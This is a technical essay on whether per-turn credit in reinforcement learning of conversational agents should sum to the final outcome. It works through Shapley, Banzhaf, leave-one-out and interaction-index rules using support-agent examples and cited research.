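# Should credit for a conversation's outcome add up across its turns?

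## What does it mean for credit to add up?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each of several actions contributed to a later result. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, the problem arises whenever the reward comes only at the end, as is now common in training language models. A model may exchange twenty messages with a customer, or take a hundred steps in a programming task, and receive a single number at the end. Training then has to turn this number into a signal for each message or step. Many methods require the amounts given to the separate messages to sum to the final number. People who say that credit "adds up" may mean any of three things, only one of which is bookkeeping.

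### One score for a whole conversation

*$\tau^2$-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setting. An AI agent talks to a simulated telecom customer whose phone has stopped working. The agent can look up and change the customer's account, and the customer can operate the phone, for instance by switching off airplane mode when the agent suggests it. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the phone works.

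A turn is one complete response or action by the agent, between two inputs from the customer or the system. The trajectory is the full sequence of turns and replies, and the outcome is the single score at the end. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule that gives a probability to each possible response. Where no program can check the result, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score it. A turn's credit is a number given to that turn for its part in the outcome. This definition is loose, and the field has not agreed on a more precise one. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) compares many measures of an action's influence but contains no definitive answer on what credit should be.

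The simplest way to train on an outcome avoids the question of whether credit adds up by giving every turn the same credit. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the policy produces several trajectories from the same starting point, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight support conversations succeed, the average is 0.25. Every turn in the two successes then gets +0.75, and every turn in the six failures gets −0.25 (many versions also rescale these numbers). Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, points out that in a failed trajectory, one bad call to a piece of software early on gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. These errors should average out over enough conversations, since helpful turns will appear more often in the successes. Long trajectories require a lot of conversations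 for this to happen, and Zhang cites a setup in which coding agents averaged about 64 turns.

Clarifying questions are a good test of whether this matters. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. The models they tested asked for it in fewer than 11% of such cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to training that rewards direct answers, and they note that a score for the whole trajectory doesn't show whether an intermediate question was good or bad.

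Credit for individual turns can improve training without adding up to the outcome. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents in two ways that differed only in the credit. One group learned from the final 0-or-1 score alone, so useful questions, mistakes and later repairs within a conversation all got the same credit. The other group also received a small bonus or penalty for each stretch of work, depending on whether the customer's next reply signalled progress or friction. This raised average success over nine test domains from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion, though most of the gain came from telecom tasks. The bonuses and penalties do not sum to the outcome or to anything else, so the case for making credit add up has to rest on more than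 the need for detail.

### A question and a fix

A small example makes the options concrete. A support agent may ask a clarifying question (C) and may give a fix (F). Write v(S) for the coalition value, the outcome expected when only the turns in the set S are present. Suppose the chances of solving the customer's problem are:

- v(neither) = 0
- v(C) = 0.1, because a customer who has to describe a fault sometimes finds it
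- v(F) = 0.3, because a blind guess is sometimes right
- v(C and F) = 0.9

The question alone adds 0.1 and the fix alone adds 0.3, which makes 0.4. Together they add 0.9. The difference is the interaction between the two turns, the part of the outcome that no sum of single-turn terms captures:

v(C and F) − v(C) − v(F) + v(neither) = 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.5

More than half of the agent's success therefore belongs to neither turn alone. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) gives the same formula for larger groups, where the result also depends on which other turns are already present. A positive result means that each of the two turns raises the other's contribution.

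The numbers depend on what "without C" means. We have to choose whether to replace C with a blank, a stock reply, or whatever the policy would have said instead, and whether the later turns stay as they were or change in response. Here, without C, the agent gives the best fix it can with what it knows, so F is a guess. Zhang's survey emphasizes these choices because each one defines a different quantity, and researchers who call all of them "credit" may be comparing different things.

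### Three senses of adding up

In the bookkeeping sense, credit adds up when the credits of all turns sum to the outcome, or to its excess over a baseline. This is the sum-to-total constraint, which game theorists call efficiency. In the example, the credits must sum to v(C and F) − v(neither) = 0.9. This is easy to satisfy, since credits of 0.45 and 0.45 work, as do 0.9 and 0, or −5 and 5.9. The constraint is a rule about the credits, so we can impose it on any outcome.

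An additive outcome is something else, a fact about the task. It means that each turn has a fixed worth and that the value of any set of turns is the baseline plus the worths of its members:

$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} w_i \quad \text{for every } S$$

For the support agent, additivity would require the pair to be worth 0.4, because the question alone is worth 0.1 and the fix alone is worth 0.3. The pair is worth 0.9, so the outcome is not additive, and no choice of credits can make it so. Credits of 0.45 and 0.45 can still sum to the total, because that requires only one equation to hold, the one for all turns together. Additivity requires an equation to hold for every subset of turns, which means four equations with two turns and 1,024 with ten. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) makes the general point about players in a game, where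 the worth of a pair need not equal the sum of the two single worths.

Credits that add up are easily confused with an outcome that is additive. When an outcome is additive, a turn's credit is what that turn contributes, whatever else happens. Bordt (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, showed that the Shapley value, the best-known rule for dividing a total, recovers exactly these contributions when a model has no interactions. When turns interact, the credits still sum to the total, but a turn's credit no longer measures a contribution that is independent of the other turns. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds the rule intuitive for additive models and conceptually limited for others.

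The remaining sense concerns what training maximises. In Pignatelli and colleagues' standard formulation, the goal of reinforcement learning is a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards along the trajectory. This holds even without turn-level credit. If the last turn's reward is the outcome and every other turn's reward is zero, the rewards sum to the outcome. This objective therefore does not require the outcome to be additive. Credits that sum correctly also do not guarantee this objective, because a developer can compute them and then train each turn only on its own credit, ignoring its effect on later turns.

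*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) shows how easily one sense of adding up can be confused with another. The paper defines the gain of a search step as the drop in uncertainty about the answer, and proves that the gains sum to the total drop because the intermediate terms cancel. It then concludes that an agent which maximises the gain at each step is in effect minimising its final uncertainty. That follows if the agent maximises the sum of the gains over the whole trajectory, but not if it takes the largest gain available at each step. In the second case, the support agent would open with a guess, which adds 0.3, rather than a question, which adds 0.1, and it would never reach 0.9 if the customer hung up after a bad guess.

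### Sensible credits that disagree

Equal shares satisfy the sum-to-total constraint but don't depend on v. Two common rules use v. One of them, credit by order of appearance, gives each turn the change in expected outcome when it arrives. The question comes first and gets 0.1 − 0 = 0.1, then the fix gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. These credits add up to the total of 0.9, and credits under this rule always add up to the total, by the same cancellation as in the proof above.

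Leave-one-out credit is the outcome with all turns present minus the outcome with one turn removed. Without the question, the outcome drops to 0.3, so the question gets 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Without the fix, it drops to 0.1, so the fix gets 0.8. These credits sum to 1.4, which is more than the 0.9 available to share.

| Rule | Question | Fix | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole outcome to every turn | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
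| Equal shares | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Order of appearance, question first | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Order of appearance, fix first | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The excess of 0.5 equals the interaction between the two turns. Removing either turn eliminates their joint benefit, so leave-one-out credit assigns the full 0.5 to each. Credit by order of appearance assigns it only to the turn that comes last. If the outcome were additive, there would be no joint benefit, and both rules would give each turn its fixed worth.

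Neither rule is a mistake. Leave-one-out credit measures what the conversation would have lost without the turn, and credit by order of appearance measures how much the expected outcome improved when the turn came. The second rule's division of credit depends heavily on the order chosen, as *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2012) notes for groups of people. The Shapley value averages over all orders, and *SAVOIR* (2026) applies it to the utterances of a dialogue. Using only the conversation's natural order would give the question 0.1, even though the fix would have been a guess without it.

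Zhu, Wu and Wang (2026), in *LOTAPO*, compared the two rules by training an agent to answer factual questions after at most three searches. For leave-one-out credit, they replaced one search and its results with a placeholder, kept everything else, and measured how much less probable the correct answer became under the current policy. For credit by order of appearance, they measured how much each search raised that probability when it happened. Agents trained on leave-one-out credit answered 28.5% of questions correctly on average over seven datasets, against 27.3% for credit by order of appearance. Adding a filter that drops any credit whose sign flips when the algorithm rescales it raised the scores to 32.6% and 28.2%. This is some evidence for judging an early search in light of later ones, though the choice of rule alone made little difference. It is weak evidence about adding up, because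 *LOTAPO* caps and rescales credits before training, so the credits the policy is trained on don't sum to a fixed total. The paper also acknowledges that its method does not explicitly model interactions among turns.

### Four ways for turns to interact

The question and the fix are complements because each is worth more with the other. In the extreme case, neither step achieves anything alone. For example, a phone has two faults, and the agent says "Switch off airplane mode" and later "I have enabled roaming for you", but service returns only after both steps. Barres and colleagues build tasks of this kind by combining separate faults and check that a task stays unsolved until every fix is in place. With two such fixes, the interaction is 1 and each fix gets a leave-one-out credit of 1, so the credits sum to twice the outcome. With five fixes, they sum to five times the outcome.

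Substitutes have the opposite effect, and their leave-one-out credits add up to less than the total. Suppose the agent says "Restart the router" and, four turns later, "Try turning the router off and on again." Either would have been enough, so removing one changes nothing and both get zero credit. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points, and each gets zero credit. Assigning credit by order of appearance does distribute the full total, but all of it goes to whoever spoke first. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in loan scoring, where two indicators record the same missed payment and reversing their order moves the credit from one to the other.

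Duplicates are common enough to matter, at least in documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested questions about long documents in which the supporting fact appeared more than once. For 41–56% of these questions, removing one copy made the fact look unnecessary, although removing every copy changed the answer. That rate may not apply to conversations, but agents repeat themselves, and customers often confirm what they have already said.

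A single error can make a whole conversation fail. Suppose a customer asks for a new delivery address, and the agent handles nine turns well but then says, "I have cancelled your order." In τ-bench, the forerunner of Barres and colleagues' test, success requires the final database to match the one correct state exactly, as *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains, so one uncorrected wrong change fails the conversation. If the good turns would have earned 1 without the error, leave-one-out credit gives the error −1 and each good turn 0, because removing one good turn still leaves a failure. The credits sum to −1, but the outcome is 0. The interaction between the error and the good turns as a group is also −1. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) treats a negative interaction as a sign of redundancy, but nothing here is redundant, so the sign alone does not distinguish harmless repetition from a fatal error.

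Order effects are harder to represent, because v(S) depends only on which turns are present. "Have you backed up your photos?" is useful before "Now reset the phone to factory settings" and useless afterwards, but v(S) gives both orders the same value. (Credit by order of appearance is a separate issue, since it depends on the order even when the outcome does not.) The 0.9 in the running example assumes that the question comes before the fix. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) describes a version of cooperative games that gives a separate value to every ordered group of players and reduces to the ordinary kind when order makes no difference. This version requires estimating many more values, since ten turns form 1,024 subsets but 9,864,101 ordered ones.

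## Why does the Shapley value make credits sum to the total?

Suppose we add turns one at a time and credit each with the change it makes to the outcome. The credits then sum to the total, whichever order we choose. The Shapley value averages these credits over all orders, so its credits also sum to the total. This doesn't explain why anyone should want them to. The original reasons concerned people sharing a gain, and only some of them apply to turns in a conversation.

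### What a place in a game is worth

In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Lloyd Shapley wanted to measure how much taking part in a game is worth to a player. Game theory assumed that players can evaluate every prospect they might face, and those prospects can include playing another game. Without a way to value games, the theory could handle only fairly simple situations. Shapley stated three axioms and proved that exactly one rule satisfies them.

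Following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the field, Shapley assumed that players cooperate, that they can transfer utility to one another, and that the coalition values v(S) describe the game adequately. The total is fixed because utility is transferable. If a group earns 90 dollars, its members can split 90 dollars and no more. Credit isn't spent or transferred between turns, so a developer can assign 1.4 units of credit for an outcome of 0.9 without running out of anything. The assumption about v(S) also fails when the order of turns affects the outcome.

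Even among people, a fixed total suits only some purposes. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, distinguishes dividing wealth fairly from helping one player judge their own prospects. Shares of wealth should sum to the wealth available, but there is no reason to expect players' separate judgements of their prospects to sum to any particular total. The Shapley value serves both purposes. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition, which is a judgement of prospects. Credit for turns looks more like a judgement than a division, since no turn receives the outcome and the credits matter only for what the policy does next time.

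### The average over all orders

Write N for the set of all n turns and |S| for the number of turns in S. The Shapley value of turn i is

$$\frac{1}{n!} \sum_{S \not\ni i} |S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!\,\bigl[v(S \text{ and } i) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every set S of turns that does not contain i, and the difference in brackets is what turn i adds to the turns in S. The factorials in front of it count the orders in which exactly the turns in S come before i. Those turns can come in |S|! orders, and the turns after i can come in (n − 1 − |S|)! orders. Dividing by n!, the number of all orders, makes the expression an average over all orders. We write the result as φᵢ(v).

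In the running example, the clarifying question adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after the fix, so its credit is (0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.35. The fix gets (0.3 + 0.8)/2 = 0.55. Together they get 0.9. We can reach the same numbers by giving each turn what it achieves alone plus half of the interaction, which is 0.1 + 0.25 for the question and 0.3 + 0.25 for the fix.

The orders are used only for averaging. Putting the fix first doesn't require replaying the conversation backwards, because the calculation just uses v(F), the chance that a fix works without the question.

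### The axioms

Modern accounts usually list four axioms, and *SAVOIR* adopts all of them for utterances in a dialogue:

- Efficiency: the credits of all turns sum to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two turns that add the same amount to every set of other turns get the same credit.
- Null player: a turn that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if v and w are two scores for the same turns, each turn's credit under v + w is its credit under v plus its credit under w.

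Shapley needed only three axioms because one of them combined two requirements. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* shows, that axiom required credits to sum to v(T) within any set T that includes every player who affects the value of some group. This guarantees efficiency and gives no credit to players who don't affect any group's value. Shapley's original axioms therefore already required credits to sum to the total.

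Under the additivity axiom, a turn's credit in the sum of two games is the sum of its credits in each. Despite its name, the axiom does not require turns to contribute independently. Suppose a second score w measures the customer's satisfaction, which is worth 0.2 and occurs only if the agent both asks and fixes. Each turn gets 0.1 under w, so under the combined score v + w, the question gets 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45 and the fix gets 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.65. Yet the turns interact under v, under w and more strongly under the sum, where the interaction is 0.7. If the outcome were additive across turns, the interaction would be zero.

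The axiom restricts how credit changes when a developer combines scores. It applies to sums and weighted averages, including averages over repeated noisy measurements. But if the developer counts a conversation as a success only when both the phone works and the customer is satisfied, the credits under the two separate scores do not determine the credits under the combined score.

### What efficiency does in the proof

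The uniqueness proof breaks a game into simple pieces. In each piece, a group R of turns produces a fixed amount c if every member is present, and nothing otherwise. Any game is a sum of such pieces, though c may be negative in some of them. The running example has three pieces, with c equal to 0.1 for the question alone, 0.3 for the fix alone, and 0.5 for the pair.

In each piece, turns outside R add nothing, so by the null player axiom they get zero credit. Turns inside R are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal credit. Efficiency sets the amount by requiring their credits to sum to c, so each gets c/|R|. Additivity then lets us add up the pieces, and the question gets 0.1 + 0.5/2 = 0.35.

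Efficiency therefore determines what share of a joint benefit each participant gets. Without it, we could give each of the two turns the whole 0.5, which produces the leave-one-out credits of 0.6 and 0.8, or none of it, which leaves them with 0.1 and 0.3. Both rules treat the turns alike and give no credit to turns that do nothing.

The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) replaced that axiom with strong monotonicity, which says that if a turn adds at least as much to every set in one game as in another, its credit must be at least as high. Only the Shapley value satisfies this together with symmetry and efficiency. The null player axiom then follows. In a game where every set is worth zero, symmetry makes all credits equal and efficiency makes them sum to zero, so each is zero. A turn that adds nothing in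 another game has the same marginal contributions as it would in this one, so it must also get zero there. Young noted that, instead of strong monotonicity, his proof needs only the assumption that a turn's credit depends solely on its own marginal contributions. Many rules meet this condition, but only the Shapley value also satisfies symmetry and efficiency.

Hart and Mas-Colell's *Potential, Value, and Consistency* derives the same rule by modifying leave-one-out credit so that it sums to the total. It defines a function P that gives every game a single number, such that the drops in P from removing each player sum to the game's total. Exactly one such function exists, and the drops are the Shapley values. In the running example, P is 0.1 for the question alone and 0.3 for the fix alone. For both turns together, P must satisfy (P − 0.3) + (P − 0.1) = 0.9, so P is 0.65. The question's credit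 is therefore 0.65 − 0.3 = 0.35, and the fix's is 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms single out the Shapley value even if we impose them only on games that we can build by adding and subtracting parts of one game, where a part keeps only some of the players. This largely removes the objection that uniqueness depends on applying the axioms to every imaginable game, including many that resemble no conversation. The objection to efficiency itself remains, since Neyman's result still assumes it.

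### Credit without a fixed total

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1981), in *Value theory without efficiency*, worked out which rules are possible without the efficiency axiom. They kept linearity and symmetry, and required that credits never fall below zero when adding turns never hurts. They also required that each player in an additive game get their fixed worth. Some such condition is needed, because otherwise we could double every Shapley value and still satisfy the remaining axioms. They called the resulting rules semivalues.

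Every semivalue is an average of a turn's marginal contributions, and the rules differ only in how they weight sets of different sizes. Dubey and colleagues showed that we can picture each one as follows. Draw a number t between 0 and 1 from some fixed distribution, include each other turn with probability t, and record what turn i adds. The choice of distribution determines the rule:

- t always 0: each turn gets what it achieves alone.
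- t always 1: each turn gets its leave-one-out credit.
- t always 1/2: each turn gets its Banzhaf value, named after John Banzhaf, who used it to measure voting power.
- t uniform between 0 and 1: each turn gets its Shapley value.

In the running example, for a given t, the question gets 0.1 + 0.5t and the fix gets 0.3 + 0.5t, so the credits sum to 0.4 + t. They reach the total of 0.9 when t averages 1/2. With more turns, an average of 1/2 is no longer enough to make the credits sum to the total. Dubey and colleagues proved that the Shapley value is the only semivalue whose credits sum to the total in every game.

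When the outcome is additive across turns, all semivalues assign the same credits, and those credits sum to the total without any added constraint. They differ only in how they credit interactions between turns. A developer who requires efficiency, meaning that credits must sum to the total, is therefore taking a position only on how to divide joint benefits and harms.

Probabilistic values are a still larger family because they don't require symmetry either. In *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, Weber (1979) interprets them as based on each player's private beliefs about which coalition will have formed by the time they join. A player's value is the contribution they expect to make. Under the Banzhaf value, every player expects to join near the middle, which cannot be true of everyone. Weber describes the Shapley value as the only semivalue that arises from consistent expectations.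 This seems to me the best intuitive explanation of why its credits add up. All players assume the same random order of joining, and in any given order their contributions sum to the total.

### Where Banzhaf and Shapley part ways

With two turns, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are identical, since both give equal weight to a turn's two marginal contributions. They can differ once there are three turns. Suppose a customer's internet works only if the agent resets the line (L) and the customer restarts the router. The agent gives the restart instruction twice, in different words (R1 and R2), and either version is enough. So v(S) is 1 if S contains L and at least one of R1 and R2, and 0 otherwise.

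The Banzhaf value averages a turn's contribution over the four possible sets of other turns. The reset makes the difference in three of them, so it gets 3/4. Each restart instruction makes the difference only when the reset is present and the other instruction is absent, so it gets 1/4. The Shapley value averages over the six possible orders of the turns instead. The reset completes the solution in the four orders where it doesn't come first, and each restart instruction completes it in one.

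| Rule | L | R1 | R2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The leave-one-out credits happen to sum to the total here, which shows that a correct sum in one game doesn't make a rule efficient.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame*, want a fixed total for teams of language models so that extra messages cannot increase the total credit. Extra messages can still shift credit from one message to another. If the agent had given the restart instruction only once, the reset and the instruction would have had Shapley values of 1/2 each. Repeating the instruction raises the reset's credit to 2/3 and lowers the combined credit for the restart instructions to 1/3, though the reset itself is no different.

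The Banzhaf value preserves a different sum, the combined credit of two players when they are merged into one. Tsai and colleagues list this property as 2-efficiency. In the example, R1 and R2 get 1/4 each, and a single restart instruction would get 1/2. This matters for conversations because the boundary between turns is partly arbitrary, and an agent can send two instructions in one message or in two. Splitting a message this way leaves its combined credit unchanged under the Banzhaf value but may change the grand total, whereas the Shapley value keeps the grand total fixed but may change the message's credit.

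Banzhaf values can be rescaled to sum to the outcome, but the divisor is a sum over everyone, so a player's credit can then swing because other players' credits change. Weber (1979) gives an example from voting. Three large players hold 40, 30 and 20 votes, a great many tiny players share the other 10, and a motion needs 55. After rescaling, the tiny players together hold almost all the power. If the largest player gives a very small share of its votes to the tiny ones, the three large players hold almost all of it instead. Leave-one-out credit can't even be rescaled when an agent has repeated a sufficient instruction and nothing else mattered, because every credit is zero.

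### Giving up the total to withstand noise

Machine-learning researchers have also dropped efficiency on purpose. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, studied how to value the examples in a training set, where v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S. Following earlier work, they argue that the values needn't sum to a particular total, because accuracy isn't money and most uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, need only a ranking. Multiplying all the values by a positive constant changes their sum but not their ranking.

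Wang and Jia's main concern is noise, because training is random and the same examples produce a different accuracy each time. To compare rules, they define a safety margin. Suppose one example adds at least τ more value than another, on average, at every subset size. The safety margin is the smallest disturbance to the values v(S), measured over all subsets together, that can reverse the ranking of such a pair. For n examples, it is τ for leave-one-out credit and $\tau \cdot 2^{n/2-1}$ for the Banzhaf value, which is the largest of any semivalue. With ten examples, the margins are τ for leave-one-out, about 5.8τ for Shapley and 16τ for Banzhaf. The Banzhaf value has a larger margin than the Shapley value because it weights all subsets equally, so an error in one of them has little effect, while the Shapley value puts a lot of weight on the few very small and very large subsets.

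In an experiment with 20 images, Wang and Jia computed the values five times, changing only the randomness in training. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.04 for Shapley and 0.86 for Banzhaf. Banzhaf's advantage was less consistent in practical tasks. When they used the values to weight examples during training, Banzhaf was best or tied for best on 11 of 13 datasets. At finding mislabelled examples, it was best on only 6 of 13, and on a fraud dataset it scored 0.47 to Shapley's 0.65.

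The Banzhaf value also takes less computation to estimate. We can draw many random subsets, including each example with probability 1/2, and take the average outcome with example i minus the average outcome without it. Every subset then helps estimate every example's value, and Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue allows such a simple comparison.

The argument about noise applies well to turns in a conversation, because an agent or a simulated customer may behave differently on each run. The argument about rankings applies less well, because training usually multiplies an update by the credit, so a credit's size matters as well as its rank. The safety margin is a worst-case guarantee against arbitrary disturbances, so it does not show that Banzhaf credit will be more accurate under the noise that actually occurs.

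### What one number per turn hides

Whatever the rule, a single credit per turn cannot describe how turns combine. The three games below have the same total and the same Shapley values, 0.35 for the question and 0.55 for the fix:

| Game | v(C) | v(F) | v(C and F) | Interaction | Loss if we remove C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.5 | 0.6 |
| Additive | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 |
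| Substitutes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The question is close to indispensable in the running example, and the agent could almost do without it in the bottom row, but the credits are the same in both. Dropping efficiency would not automatically help, since the Banzhaf values are also the same. Three numbers describe each game (with v(neither) set to zero), and two credits cannot preserve all three. Leave-one-out credits differ between these games, but they are the same for some other games that differ.

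Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, proposed reporting the information that the Shapley value loses. The four subsets can be drawn as the corners of a square, where each edge adds one turn. We look for a game in which only adding the question changes anything, by 0.1 along one edge and by 0.6 along the opposite edge. No such game exists, because the two routes from the empty set to the full set would give different totals. The closest game by least squares has a total of 0.35, which is the question's Shapley value. It misses the desired change on each of the four edges by 0.125, a quarter of the interaction. These misses form the residual. The residual is zero only if the turn adds the same amount to every set, so a large one means that the turn's credit depends heavily on which other turns are present. The size of the misses does not show whether the turns are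 complements or substitutes, because an interaction of −0.5 would give misses of the same size with opposite signs.

### Credit for pairs

An interaction index gives credit to groups as well as to single turns. For a pair i and j and a set T of other turns, write the interaction in the presence of T as

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

An index averages this number over the possible sets T. Three well-known indices use different weights:

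$$\text{Shapley interaction index:}\quad \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T)$$

$$\text{Shapley-Taylor:}\quad \frac{2}{n}\sum_{T} \binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\Delta_{ij}(T)$$

$$\text{Faith-Shap:}\quad 6\sum_{T} \frac{(|T|+1)!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{(n+1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T)$$

Each sum runs over all sets T that contain neither i nor j. The formulas for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap apply when the index includes no interactions larger than pairs.

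Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens gave axioms for the Shapley interaction index in 1999. The index treats a pair of turns as one player, places that player in a random order with the other turns, and averages the pair's interaction over the possible sets of turns before it. Single turns keep their Shapley values, which already sum to the total, so adding credits for pairs usually violates efficiency.

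Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) restored efficiency in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. Their index credits a single turn only with what it achieves alone. To credit a pair, they put all turns in a random order and measure the pair's interaction given the turns that come before both members. Tsai and colleagues' Faith-Shap credits also sum to the total, but they are chosen for single turns and pairs so that, for every subset S of turns, the credits inside S sum as closely as possible to v(S).

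The conversation about the router shows how the three differ:

| Index | L | R1 | R2 | L and R1 | L and R2 | R1 and R2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Under all three indices, the reset complements each restart instruction, and the two restart instructions are substitutes. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index can amplify interactions because it isn't efficient. Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor favours the largest groups at the expense of smaller ones. Faith-Shap oddly gives each turn 0.17 for its individual effect, although no turn achieves anything alone. The axioms for single players determine a unique rule, but their natural extensions to pairs don't,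 so each index needs an extra principle that people can reasonably reject.

A training algorithm that updates each turn needs a number for each turn, so we have to divide each pair's credit between its two turns. If we split it equally, Shapley-Taylor gives the reset 0.33 + 0.33 = 0.67 and Faith-Shap gives it 0.17 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.67. Both equal the Shapley value, because the split credits satisfy all four of the original axioms and only the Shapley value does. Interaction indices are a good way to inspect a conversation, but with equal splits they give each turn the same credit as the Shapley value.

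### Turns that come in order

Averaging over all orders makes sense for shareholders, who may join a coalition in any order. But turns have a fixed order, and some subsets of them make little sense as conversations. For example, "Great, now try the other cable" is hard to evaluate without the turn about the first cable.

Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern (1992), in *The Shapley Value for Cooperative Games Under Precedence Constraints*, adapted the value to cases where a player may join only after certain others have joined. Their rule averages the value each player adds over the orders that respect this constraint. Each permitted order still distributes the full total, so efficiency still holds, but symmetry does not hold in its original form. If a group of players produces something only when complete, each member's credit is proportional to how often it comes last among the group in the permitted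 orders. Suppose an agent must ask two questions, in either order, before it can give a fix, and the outcome is 1 only with all three turns. The fix always comes last, so it gets 1 and the questions get 0, whereas the ordinary Shapley value would give each turn 1/3.

When every turn must follow all earlier ones, only one order remains, so the calculation again assigns credit by order of appearance. Ten turns then require 11 coalition values instead of 1,024, and each is the value of an opening part of a real conversation.

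The drawback is that the credits no longer depend on v(F), how well the fix would have worked without the question. If a blind fix never worked, the question's ordinary Shapley value would rise from 0.35 to 0.5. If a blind fix worked 80% of the time, it would fall to 0.1. Under the strict order, the question gets 0.1 in every case, whether it made the fix possible or the agent could have skipped it with little loss.

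*Asymmetric Shapley Values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2020) drops symmetry and lets the user choose how much weight each order gets, for example to favour orders in which causes come before their effects. In the running example, if orders with the question first get a total weight of p, the question's credit is 0.6 − 0.5p and the fix's credit is 0.3 + 0.5p. The sum is 0.9 for every p. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley values, and p = 1 gives the strict order. Requiring credits to add up therefore does very little to determine how much credit an early question deserves. In this example, the question's credit can be anything from 0.1 to 0.6, even if each credit must be an average of real marginal contributions.

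### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) raises a more general doubt about credits that add up. It considers rules that attribute a model's output to the features of its input, and assumes the rules are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency, and here it means that the credits sum to the model's output for the given input minus its average output over some baseline. Linearity corresponds to the additivity axiom. Shapley-based attribution satisfies both.

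Their theorem is about using only the credits to infer how the model behaves near the input, for example whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. If the class of possible models is rich enough, no test based on the credits can guarantee better results than random guessing. More exactly, over all models in the class, the test's worst rate of correct "yes" answers plus its worst rate of correct "no" answers is at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves.

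If a model has a single feature, completeness forces that feature's credit to equal the output minus the baseline average. Two models can have the same output at an input and the same average, even though one is rising at that input and the other is falling. The feature gets the same credit in both, so no test that uses only the credits can tell the models apart. With several features, linearity lets us build the same pair of models from separate one-feature parts.

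Three assumptions limit where this result applies. First, the models must be able to change sharply near the input and compensate elsewhere, as neural networks can but linear models cannot. Second, the guarantee has to hold for the worst model in the class, so a test may still do well on typical models. Third, the question has to be about small changes to the input, whereas credit for turns usually depends on whether a turn is present.

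Still, something similar can happen with whole turns. Suppose the question alone solves the problem 90% of the time, the fix alone always solves it, and both together solve it 90% of the time because the question confuses some customers. The question's Shapley value is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, but removing it would raise the outcome from 0.9 to 1, so a positive credit doesn't necessarily mean that the conversation needed the turn.

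One defence of Shapley attribution is that it was never meant to answer such questions. It compares the input with a baseline, averaged over many contexts, so a person who wants the local slope should compute that instead. A more constructive defence treats the credits as a summary. Tsai and colleagues describe Shapley values as the coefficients of the additive approximation that best fits v under a particular weighting while matching the total exactly. In the running example, credits of 0.35 and 0.55 each overstate what the turn achieves alone by 0.25, but no other pair that sums to 0.9 has a smaller squared error. If interactions are weak, the summary is accurate, and the credits can be used to answer most questions about single turns reasonably well.

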